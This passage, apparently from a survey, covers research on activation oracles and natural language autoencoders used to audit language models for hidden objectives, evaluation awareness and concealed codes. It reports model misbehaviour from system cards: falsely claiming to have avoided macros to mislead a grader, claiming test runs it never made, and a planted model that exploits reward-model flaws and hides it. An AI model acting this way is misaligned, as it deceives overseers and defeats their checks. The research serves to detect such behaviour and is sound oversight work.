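An oracle answers in the same tone whether it has the secret word right or wrong. Every question in its training data has an answer, so it doesn't learn to decline. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) tested whether an oracle's correct answers can be told apart from its wrong ones. They ran the Taboo test on four oracles, built on Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. For each oracle, they tested each method on 6,000 cases, which combined 20 secret words, 100 prompts for the target model and three wordings of the question.

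Besides AUROC, they report the expected calibration error. It sorts answers into ten groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in group b and N is the total number of answers. One oracle gave its confidence as 100% for almost every answer, but 21.7% of its answers were correct, so its calibration error was 0.78.

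The table gives the range over the four oracles:

| Source of the confidence score | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each of the 20 candidate words | 53–65% | 0.92–0.96 | 0.08–0.13 |
| Agreement among 20 sampled answers | 22–43% | 0.72–0.89 | 0.06–0.18 |
| Probability of the written answer | 22–43% | 0.67–0.91 | 0.04–0.26 |
| Probability of the label "very high" | 22–43% | 0.64–0.81 | 0.07–0.43 |
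| A number from 0 to 100 that the oracle writes | 22–43% | 0.40–0.53 | 0.56–0.78 |

Scoring the candidates improved both accuracy and the confidence scores. Between 98% and 100% of the wrong free-text answers named none of the 20 words, and many were generic, such as "secret" or "password". Suppose an oracle gives "secret" a probability of 0.4, the true word "moon" 0.2, and the other 19 candidates 0.1 in total. In free text, its most likely answer is "secret". If only the candidates count, its most likely answer is "moon", with a probability of 0.2/0.3, or 67%.

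When the oracle's written answer named no candidate, this method found the right word 32% to 48% of the time, compared with 5% for guessing. So the oracle's output probabilities contained information that was missing from its written answers, as with the YES−NO score for the logic problems.

Some of the advantage comes from the list itself, which narrows the secret to 20 words. If the secret were missing from the list, the method would still pick a candidate, and the 20 confidence scores would still add up to 1. An auditor's list might also contain words that are close in meaning and harder to tell apart.

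When the answer must be free text, Torrielli and colleagues recommend measuring confidence by agreement among 20 samples, mainly because this measure is the most dependably calibrated across oracles. The probability of the written answer ranks answers about as well and needs only one sample, but its calibration error reached 0.26. Labelled examples can reduce that error. They can also improve the agreement score if they are used to choose how much randomness to use in sampling, and five secret words with known answers were enough for this.

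Bauer and colleagues filtered an oracle's answers by how often repeated samples agreed. On a secret-word task, 46.6% of the oracle's answers were right. Keeping only those on which at least eight of ten samples agreed raised accuracy to 94.3%, but left 19.4% of the cases.

As with semantic entropy, agreement between samples can't detect a mistake that the model repeats. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept giving 10 and 12, even when the true answer was −8,369. Samples from such an oracle could agree almost perfectly. The Taboo test had few errors of this kind, and all four oracles were trained with the same recipe, so agreement may be less reliable on other questions.

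### Concepts that an oracle learns to leave out

An auditor might expect an oracle to work best if it is trained on activations from the very model under suspicion. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found the opposite. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to keep one of five words secret: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. For each copy they trained an oracle, always with the same questions and settings, so that only the source of the activations differed. They then compared three kinds of oracle on the models that gave hints most freely:

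| Model that supplied the oracle's training activations | Exact word | Exact word or close in meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Original Qwen3-8B | 94% | 99% |
| A model with a different secret word | 71% | 86% |
| A model with the same secret word | 35% | 51% |

Each oracle's blind spot was specific to the secret word of the model it was trained on. When a model had two secret words, "leaf" and "moon", an oracle trained on a "leaf" model gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and an oracle trained on a "moon" model did the reverse. For models trained to refuse all requests for the word, every oracle did worse and the differences were smaller.

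A plausible explanation is that nearly all the training activations contained a trace of the secret word, but the correct answers almost never involved it, so ignoring the trace would have lowered the loss.

The information does seem to reach the oracles with a blind spot. A linear probe on a late layer of these oracles identified the secret word about 93% of the time when the target model was giving hints, almost as often as a probe on the oracle trained on the original model. But the probe's training and test data came from the same ten target models, so the probe may have identified the target model rather than the secret word.

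Two other results are more convincing. Bersia and Gaintseva converted the activations at that layer directly into scores for every word in the vocabulary. With hints from a "leaf" model, the word "leaf" had a median rank of 3 in the oracle trained on the original model and 8,788 in the oracle trained on the "leaf" model. They also removed the LoRA changes from a few layers at a time. Removing them from layers 18 to 23 restored the missing word's probability the most, so much of the problem lies in what the oracle learned in those layers.

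This evidence comes from five words in one 8-billion-parameter model, but a second experiment supports the same conclusion. *Activation oracles significantly underperform* takes two models that already have an unusual behaviour, one involving Italian food and the other military submarines, and reports that oracles trained from them rarely identify it. One remedy is to train the oracle on a version of the model from before the behaviour appeared, but that version may not exist, because some behaviours emerge during a model's first stage of training.

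An oracle that misses a concept still gives fluent and often correct answers about everything else, so an auditor may not notice the gap. A probe can also miss a concept, but the auditor who trains it has chosen the concept and can measure the misses on labelled examples.

### Known answers and closed questions

A user can ask an oracle anything, but training it requires questions with known answers. Those answers come from instructions, labelled datasets and surrounding text, so the activation may not contain them. When it doesn't, training rewards a good guess. Bauer and colleagues criticise the *LatentQA* questions for this reason. Their own questions reduce the risk but don't remove it, because a language model determines what is "plausibly answerable" without access to the activations.

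Training questions also affect what an oracle can do, much as they do for probes. *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) compares two oracles that differ only in their training data. Training on the paper's own data raised the AUROC for detecting reward hacking (a model exploiting flaws in how its work is graded) from 0.808 to 0.950, but lowered it on the other four tests. The average over all five fell from 0.849 to 0.817.

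Researchers often measure reliability by turning the open question back into a closed one. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) asks an oracle whether the target model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment, then compares the oracle's scores for those two words, with the options in both orders. This gives a number that researchers can test like a probe's score. If they have labels for the property, a linear probe may do at least as well with less computation.

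An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually has neither labels nor a list of candidates. Torrielli and colleagues consider this the hardest and most important case. Without labels, agreement and answer probability still ranked correct answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of at least 0.66 on every oracle, which helps an auditor decide what to check first. The auditor then has to confirm each answer another way, such as by testing the target model's behaviour. Bauer and colleagues expect better oracles to come from natural language autoencoders, which learn to describe activations without labelled answers.

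## Describing activations in free text with natural language autoencoders

Nobody has a set of correct descriptions of activations to train on, so a natural language autoencoder (NLA) is trained by testing whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description alone. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained NLAs for three models from their employer, Anthropic: Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

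### From activation to text and back

An NLA has two parts, a verbalizer and a reconstructor, and both start as copies of the target model. The verbalizer's prompt contains an instruction to describe a vector, along with a placeholder token. The researchers replace the vector that normally represents this token with the activation h, scaled by a fixed factor. The verbalizer then writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. Unlike an oracle, it gets the same prompt every time, so it gets no hints from a question about what to look for.

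The reconstructor reads only z. It consists of the target model's layers up to the one that h came from, plus a learned linear map that turns its activation at the last token into a vector AR(z). The loss is the average squared distance between this vector and the original:

L = E‖h − AR(z)‖²

The average is over activations from a large body of text and over the descriptions that the verbalizer might write for each one. The researchers first scale every activation to length 1. They report the fraction of variance explained:

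FVE = 1 − L / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 means the reconstructions are no better than always guessing h̄, and an FVE of 1 means they are perfect. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.50 from h̄, and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the FVE is 0.70.

FVE measures how much of the vector's variance a description accounts for, which can be very different from how important the information is. A description with an FVE of 0.70 therefore doesn't necessarily contain 70% of what a reader would want to know. If a hidden goal accounted for 0.5% of the variance, mentioning it would raise the FVE by only about 0.005, and the verbalizer might raise it more by using those words to describe the text's genre.

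### The warm start and the two updates

An unmodified copy of the target model writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with supervised training. They cut off passages at random points, store the activation at the last remaining token, and have Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the remaining text. The verbalizer learns to write the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. This warm start usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

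The request to Opus asks for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", the summary describes the need to complete the name of the Joseon dynasty, the formal style and the sequence of events. The verbalizer therefore starts out imitating Opus's guesses about which features another model is using. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

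After the warm start, the two parts train together without summaries. The verbalizer's output is a series of sampled words, so the researchers can't simply pass the reconstruction error back through it as they would in an ordinary autoencoder. They use reinforcement learning, which makes text more likely if it earns a high reward. The basic reward for a description is the negative of its reconstruction error:

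r = −‖h − AR(z)‖²

For the NLAs of open models, they used a method called GRPO, which samples several descriptions of the same activation and compares their rewards:

A_i = (r_i − mean of r) / standard deviation of r

Suppose four descriptions lead to errors of 0.30, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20. Their values of A are −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. The update makes the fourth description more likely and the first less likely, although no one has checked whether either is true.

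The reconstructor's update is one gradient descent step of ordinary regression, with the sampled descriptions as inputs, the original activations as targets, and squared error as the loss. The verbalizer and reconstructor are updated on the same batch, but the verbalizer's reward is computed with the reconstructor held fixed during each step.

The loss doesn't require readable text, so the two models could develop a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE rose. To keep the text readable, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use both the warm start and a penalty based on the KL divergence, which measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those of a reference model. The penalty lowers the verbalizer's reward for a string of odd tokens, even one that helps the reconstructor, because the reference model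 would give that string a very low probability.

Each doubling of the number of training steps raises the FVE by about the same amount. The final NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model, reinforcement learning raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 in a day and a half on 16 H100 chips.

Using an NLA also takes a lot of compute. At 500 tokens per description, describing every token of a 300-token response takes about 150,000 tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider describing every token impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, while a linear probe could process every token with almost no extra compute.

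### What the reconstruction reward favours

Chalnev independently developed nearly the same method in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*, but is more sceptical about what it produces. The verbalizer and reconstructor read the middle layer of Qwen3-8B. Training began with a warm start on about 50,000 examples from the LatentQA data and from predicting nearby text, followed by 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with descriptions limited to 128 tokens.

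The rebuilt activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to the originals, which isn't comparable with an FVE of 0.8. For two vectors of length 1, a cosine similarity of 0.8 means a squared error of 0.4. The FVE also depends on how much the activations vary. It would be 0.6 if the activations averaged to zero, and only 0.2 if a component shared by all of them made up half of their squared length.

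The descriptions were specific enough to identify an activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but they often changed details. In a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, the description for the word "She" was about Sarah giving away marbles. It kept the structure of a female character giving away countable objects.

Chalnev then had GPT-5 answer yes/no questions from the descriptions and compared its accuracy with that of a linear probe on the same last-token activations:

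| Property | Linear probe | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative film review | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Gender of a biography's subject | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Sports or other news | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Past or other tense | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Singular or plural | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Language of the text | 99.5% | 50.7% |

Adding text in other languages to the training data raised the last score to 78.5%. The probe has the advantage of labelled examples for each property, whereas the verbalizer writes its description without being given the property to be tested. Even so, the results show that a description can omit information that is easy to read from the activation. A clearer example is multiplication with two-digit answers, where a linear probe always identified the first digit of the answer, while the descriptions never contained the exact answer and mostly mentioned numbers such as 5,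 10 and 12.

Chalnev mainly objects that the reward favours any text that puts the reconstructor in a state similar to the target model's. Since the reconstructor is a version of the target model, the easiest way to do this might be to reproduce the original prompt. An auditor would learn nothing from such a description beyond what is already in the prompt. Like an activation oracle, the verbalizer can also guess the context and reason from it, so it might report the answer to a maths problem before the target model has computed it.

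Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recognise both risks. Their descriptions sometimes quote the context word for word, but they argue that a description cannot copy all of it, because the contexts in their training data are longer than the 500 tokens available. A description could still copy the last few sentences, which may account for much of an activation.

### Tests with known answers

Descriptions should at least become more informative as reconstruction improves. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this on five tasks where they could anticipate some of the information in the activation, such as a user's occupation implied by the conversation. A language model graded whether the descriptions revealed this information. For all three Claude models, scores improved as training raised the FVE.

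Some gains were small. On the classification task, the NLA for Opus 4.6 rose only from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability came before reinforcement learning had done much. The researchers suggest that the activation may not contain the remaining information, that the information may be hard to put into words, or that the test may be noisy. FVE is a poor way to compare different models. The Opus 4.6 NLA had the lowest FVE of the three throughout training but the best scores on four of the five tasks.

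Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The tasks can therefore show whether an NLA is improving, but not whether an auditor would learn more from it than from reading the text.

A further experiment tested whether NLAs lead to better activation oracles. The researchers took verbalizers from several stages of training and fine-tuned them on the LatentQA questions. The resulting oracles beat one trained on those questions alone, but more reinforcement learning didn't reliably help, and the warm start alone sometimes did better. A simpler preparation, in which the model learns to reproduce the text just before an activation, was often as good and took less compute. Rewording a question could shift an oracle's score by 10% in either direction.

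### Hidden codes and false claims

If the two models had developed a private code, it might depend on the exact choice or order of words. To test this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstructions became. Paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points or translating them into French caused only small drops in FVE, and the drops did not grow during training. This is good evidence against a code based on wording, but it doesn't rule out one that survives translation, such as mentioning a certain topic to signal something unrelated.

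Summarising a description in two or three sentences also lowered the FVE substantially, as did rewriting it to make it coherent. The researchers note that both changes remove information. The rewriting removed contradictory claims, among other things, yet the reconstructor did better when the description still contained them, even though they couldn't all be true.

The same thing happens with confabulations, claims that the target model's input doesn't support. To study them, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims and judge each one. The judge made some mistakes of its own. For a passage on Korean historical records, a description might contain claims at three levels of detail:

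| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Theme | The content concerns records of the Joseon dynasty |
| Named entity | The text mentions a historical figure called Jungjong |
| Specific detail | The text contains a particular quotation |

Claims about themes were true more often than claims about details. Most false claims were still related to the text. For example, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, the annals of the Joseon dynasty, although the passage did not mention them.

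The reward helps to explain why such claims survive training. If naming the annals moves the reconstruction towards Korean history, the error falls and the verbalizer earns more reward, even if the passage never mentions them. Tests that deleted claims one at a time support this explanation. Deleting true claims increased the reconstruction error most, but deleting false claims related to the text increased it more than deleting unrelated false ones. These differences appeared only on average, so the reconstructor is a weak check on any single claim.

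The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, at a level the researchers call substantial, even though true claims help more. The quality of the writing declined steadily.

Repetition is a more useful sign. When the researchers ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text, claims that appeared at several positions were more likely to be true. They therefore read descriptions for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. But the ten activations come from nearly the same context, so the verbalizer could repeat a mistake at all of them, much as a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

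These checks apply only to claims about the input text, because they rely on comparing a claim with that text. They can't test a claim that the model is planning or suspects something. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found strong agreement between descriptions and sparse autoencoder features, which offers some support for such claims, but the features are usually broader than the claims. For example, a feature for deception wouldn't confirm a statement about whom the model is deceiving and why.

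### Changing a rhyme by editing its description

Another way to test a claim about the model's internal state is to change that state and see whether the output changes as predicted. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with the opening of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally completes it with a line about a starving rabbit. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

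The experiment had four steps:

1. The verbalizer described the activation at the line break, giving z.
2. The researchers edited the text, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrots" with "cheese", to give z′.
3. The reconstructor turned both texts into vectors, and the researchers took the difference, Δ = AR(z′) − AR(z).
4. They added this difference to the original activation at the line break and let the model continue.

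The last step scales the difference to a chosen share α of the activation's length:

h → h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

If h has length 200 and α is 0.5, the added vector has length 100. The reconstructions are imperfect, but taking their difference cancels any errors the reconstructor makes in the same way for both texts, leaving mainly the effect of the edit.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some completions were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". "Mouse" doesn't rhyme with "grab it", so the edit seems to have overridden the rhyme instead of giving the model a new plan that worked. Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction did not change Opus 4.6's output, but in Haiku 3.5 it consistently produced "mouse" at a layer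 where earlier work had located the planning.

The added vector might have made the word "mouse" more likely without affecting any plan. A second experiment reduces this worry. The model's instructions contained a formula that rewards even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number and didn't mention the reward. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers were penalised instead of rewarded, and steered at a single token in the instructions. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after steering with a random vector. The edit contained no number for the model to repeat, so the change must have affected something earlier in its choice. However, the result did not replicate on the public version of the model, and the rate of even answers depended strongly on the size of the reward.

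Both experiments test the reconstructor more directly than the verbalizer. A researcher could write a description about a rabbit by hand, edit it in the same way and perhaps get a similar vector. The successful steering shows that the edited words correspond to directions that affect the output, but it doesn't establish that the rest of the description is accurate.

### Evaluation awareness without a known answer

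The most important use so far concerns evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well because it recognises a safety test, the test is poor evidence of how it will behave in real use. Models sometimes write that they suspect a test, but they could also recognise one without mentioning it.

In one of Anthropic's tests, a model learns that an engineer plans to shut it down and that the same engineer is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer, and its written reasoning didn't mention suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations included the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

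To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript's responses and had a language model grade the NLA description of each one. A transcript counted as aware if the grader flagged at least one description. The grader agreed with hand labels from two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions.

This rule has the same weakness as taking the maximum of a probe's scores, since one false alarm is enough to flag a conversation. Even so, Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the method flagged less than 1% of real claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

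Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that ought to affect the belief and checked whether the measurement moved in the expected direction.

The researchers first compared tests with real use. Measured test awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. Anthropic reports rates of 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and 16% for a test of whether the model takes destructive actions while coding. The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from programming work inside the company, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treat this 4% as a rough noise floor, but with only 50 transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

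For the second comparison, they steered the model with a vector computed from two prompts, one saying that the model was being tested and the other a matched control. On all six evaluations they tried, measured awareness rose when they added the vector and fell when they subtracted it. The third comparison used more realistic prompts. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry problem became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness was the same or lower on all eleven evaluations, although several differences were within the noise.

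Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that NLAs can detect awareness that a model doesn't express. The three results fit that conclusion, but each has another possible explanation. As with probes for evaluation awareness, the measurement may respond to the format of benchmarks, which the realistic versions partly remove. A verbalizer could pick up this format from the activation and mention an evaluation even if the target model had not concluded that it was being evaluated. The grader was designed to ignore descriptions that merely identify a task's format or subject, which reduces the problem, but some flagged descriptions named SWE-bench itself.

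Steering avoids the format problem because the prompts stay the same. But it changes the activations by adding a vector that represents testing, so a verbalizer that reads them may mention tests even if the model's belief hasn't changed.

The blackmail test allows a partial check, because the model sometimes wrote that it suspected a test. Measured awareness was lower than the rate of written suspicion. One reason is that a sample of 50 random tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short remark. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to the remark did not mention awareness. An NLA can therefore miss a suspicion stated in the text, so a low score is weak evidence that a model believed a test was real.

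The researchers also warn against reading the percentages as probabilities. A rate of 20% doesn't mean the model thinks it is in a test 20% of the time, and flagging a transcript on one description out of 50 is an arbitrary rule. The rates are more useful for comparing evaluations or prompts.

Asking the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test, much as Tillman and Mossing did for other properties, would take less compute than using an NLA. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give two reasons to prefer an NLA. The model might work out the answer only when asked, and it might answer dishonestly. They didn't compare the two methods or test a linear probe on the same transcripts.

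### Finding a hidden objective

When researchers plant a secret in a model, they can check an audit's findings against it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in reward models, which score responses during training. Those researchers first trained it on invented documents about a University of Oxford study that listed 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of these flaws and conceal that it was doing so.

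The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered the root cause, that the model knew its odd habits exploited flaws in reward models. Without access to the training data, it won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% without one, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic. In a typical win, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and then found NLA descriptions that linked this to known biases in reward models.

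This is a clear improvement, but the agent still failed in at least 85% of its attempts. Several choices also helped the NLA, including training it on a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had found signs of the objective. Descriptions from NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but not the reward models behind them. An auditor who doesn't know the objective wouldn't know which layer to choose.

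The verbalizer also started as a copy of the model under audit, so it had itself learned about the Oxford study, even though the NLA's own training data never mentioned it. The researchers describe the result as drawing out what the model already knew. This may be fine for an audit, where the aim is to find the secret, but a mention of the study could come from the verbalizer's memory rather than the activation. Starting from the suspect model also risks omitting the secret, because Bersia and Gaintseva's oracles learned to leave out the secret word of the model that supplied their training activations.

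NLAs didn't significantly increase the number of odd habits that the agent found. They also didn't help when the agent could search the documents from the first stage of training, because it often searched for "reward model" and found the invented study almost immediately. An NLA is most useful here when the agent can't search those documents.

### Use in Anthropic's audits

Anthropic also used NLAs while preparing Opus 4.6 for release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the model began to write in it, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned Russian before the word "vodka", a possible cue, had appeared. The model also still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka"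 to "champagne". The researchers suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response, and they later found such examples.

In another case, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that. A separate method that traces which features influence an output supported this explanation. The NLA provided only a hypothesis in both cases, and the convincing evidence came from other sources.

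Later audits applied the method to cases that are harder to confirm. Anthropic's *System Card* (April 2026) for Claude Mythos Preview includes a training task that the model had to complete without macros, a kind of coding shortcut. The model used a macro anyway and added a line stating that it had not. The NLA descriptions described this line as a way to mislead a grader, although the model's written output never mentioned a grader.

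Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a Claude-based investigator that used NLA to help it read transcripts and look for places where the model's internal state seemed to differ from what it had written or done. Claude grouped the findings into patterns, and people reviewed them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model released in September, describes the same procedure.

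One transcript simulated months of conversation with a user who had become dependent on the model for emotional support. The model behaved well, declining to make major decisions for the user and suggesting a therapist. The conversation never mentioned grading, but descriptions of the activations at several tokens called it a graded exercise, one of them using the phrase "a reward-model scoring example". Much later, the model's visible reasoning briefly raised the possibility that the scenario was a roleplay or a test.

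In another transcript, the model wrote two strategies for a computer opponent in a browser game and stated that the second won decisively "in my runs", although it had no way to run code in that session. The NLA's descriptions of the activations at those words included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session". A careful reader could have caught the false statement from the transcript alone. The NLA adds evidence that the model represented the statement as false when it wrote it, which would make it closer to a lie than to a mistake. But a verbalizer could also have guessed that the code was never run if it recognised a passage about test results in a chat.

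Anthropic found no signs of significant misalignment in these patterns and considers them consistent with earlier models. The audit covered transcripts that monitoring had flagged as concerning, mostly from an early snapshot of the model, so it can't show how common the patterns are. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the NLA would falsely indicate hidden awareness or wrongdoing.

People outside Anthropic can run such checks on smaller models. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) announced public access to Anthropic's NLAs for Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B through Neuronpedia, a website for interpretability research. Users can request descriptions of up to 1,920 tokens an hour. Lin and Chanin warn that the descriptions can be wrong and ask researchers to contribute tests that are reliable and hard to game.

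## Independent tests of free-text descriptions of activations

A high reconstruction score shows that a second model can rebuild an activation from a description, but an auditor needs to know whether the description is true and whether it adds anything to the transcript. Several groups tested verbalizers on these points in 2025 and 2026. Not every test was strictly independent, because some of the researchers had helped develop the methods, but several of their results are unfavourable.

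### Questions that the input text already answers

A verbalizer can answer correctly without revealing anything about the target model if the answers follow from the text the model read. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues checked whether earlier tests of Patchscopes and LatentQA had this problem (*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, 2026). In those tests, the target model reads a text that mentions a subject, such as the United States, and the verbalizer has to name a related fact, such as its currency. Li and colleagues added a baseline that got the text and the question but no activations.

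With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as both target model and verbalizer, the baseline averaged 64% accuracy, the same as the LatentQA verbalizer, while Patchscopes averaged 38%. With Ministral-8B-Instruct, the baseline scored 68%, higher than both methods. These tests could be passed without activations, though the verbalizers may still have used them.

The verbalizers may also have worked by reconstructing the text, as Jakkli and colleagues later suspected activation oracles of doing. To measure how well reconstruction alone would do, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to rebuild a text from its activations, then gave the rebuilt text and the question to an ordinary Llama. With the activations of every token at one layer, this method averaged 64% across the six kinds of fact, again level with the LatentQA verbalizer. With a single activation, it averaged about 31%, somewhat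 below Patchscopes, which gets one attempt for each layer of the model.

A test for privileged information needs facts that the target model has learned and the verbalizer hasn't. Li and colleagues fine-tuned target models on biographies of fictional people, each with six attributes, including a country and a favourite food. In one version the attributes suited the names, in another they were shuffled, and in a third both the names and the attributes were made-up words. The LatentQA verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the second and 0% in the third. Patchscopes also scored zero on all six attributes in the third version, although the target model had learned them.

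The verbalizer seems to have guessed from the names, because when it read activations from the model trained on shuffled attributes, its answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones. Li and colleagues also tried the reverse, training the verbalizer on fictional people whom the target model had never encountered. The LatentQA verbalizer still gave the correct attributes 12% to 45% of the time, though they can't have come from the activations. Some of these answers were probably lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible values in this version.

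These results show that a verbalizer falls back on its own knowledge. They are weaker evidence that it can't read the target model's knowledge, because the activations at the tokens it read may not have contained the attributes. Even a linear probe got only 18% to 38% right on the version with at most ten values.

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report a more favourable result in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They asked Qwen3-8B for the age group of a blog's author, the period of a piece of prose and the native language of someone writing in English. Qwen answered either from the text or from NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random tokens. Over 32 wordings of each question, its answers were nearly always more accurate with the descriptions. Its activations therefore contain information that its answers from the text don't reflect well.

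However, this information can be inferred without the activations, since Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, was much more accurate than Qwen when it read only the text. The NLA may also have learned to mention such attributes from Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wrote the summaries for the NLA's warm start. But the scores rose sharply in the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning, which used no summaries, so imitation probably doesn't explain all of the result.

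### Three judges of a description

The most detailed study of whether the claims in NLA descriptions are true is by Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*. They used one language model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, as three separate judges and gave each only what it needed:

| Judge | What it sees | What it does |
|---|---|---|
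| Utility | The description and a question with possible answers | Picks an answer |
| Source support | The description and the text before the activation | Labels each claim as supported, contradicted or unsupported |
| Writing | The description | Counts unclear, conflicting or repetitive passages |

The utility judge did not see the text, because it could otherwise have answered from the text and made a useless description look informative. It had to answer questions about 12 properties of the text, such as its topic and tense, and pick which of ten passages came next. It also had to predict whether the target model would answer a request, refuse it or ask for clarification.

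These are the results for four NLAs that Anthropic released, as percentages:

| Target model | Claims unsupported or contradicted | Share of the description in such claims | Text properties identified | True continuation picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 74.8 | 79.4 | 98.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1 | 67.5 | 84.7 | 96.6 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 76.3 | 55.4 | 85.7 | 98.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76.4 | 56.9 | 82.7 | 99.0 |

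A reader who sees only a description can nearly always pick out the passage that follows, even though at least three-quarters of the claims have no support in the text. An example from Lek and colleagues shows how both can happen. The source text says that Jonn Hart is the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description gives three different real names, all wrong, but it correctly indicates that the text has just given someone's real name. That is enough to recognise the next passage unless another candidate is about a similar person.

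The share of unsupported claims may also be somewhat higher than the actual error rate. NLA descriptions often include guesses about what comes next, and a judge given only the text so far may count a reasonable guess as unsupported.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested what happens when the candidates are similar. For each of about 95 real conversations per target model, a language model wrote a short true account, then made false versions by changing one or two claims. A monitor ranked the accounts using an NLA description, and Denamganaï measured how much the description helped:

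gain = (score − floor) / (1 − floor)

The floor is the monitor's score when it gets evidence from the wrong conversation. If it scores 0.5 with the wrong description and 0.6 with the right one, the gain is 20%.

For Qwen2.5-7B, monitors that used the descriptions or the reconstructor had gains of 58% to 74% at identifying which conversation an account was about. A language model that read the descriptions had a gain of 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma-3-12B at separating the true account from its close rivals, compared with 92% to 100% when it read the transcript. An activation oracle's answers did little better than the NLA's descriptions, with a gain of 19%.

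Lek and colleagues found that their descriptions did carry some detail. They compared the description of each text with that of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". In NLAs they trained themselves, the right description initially made the correct answer about two to three times as probable as the wrong description did. After a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning, the factor was between 3 and 11, though part of this increase could come from the wrong descriptions becoming more misleading.

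In the same training runs, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as reconstruction improved. An index of the two correlated with the FVE at 0.78 to 0.96, depending on the model. The index and the FVE both rise during training, so the correlation doesn't show that one causes the other. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs stayed roughly flat.

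### False descriptions that reconstruct well

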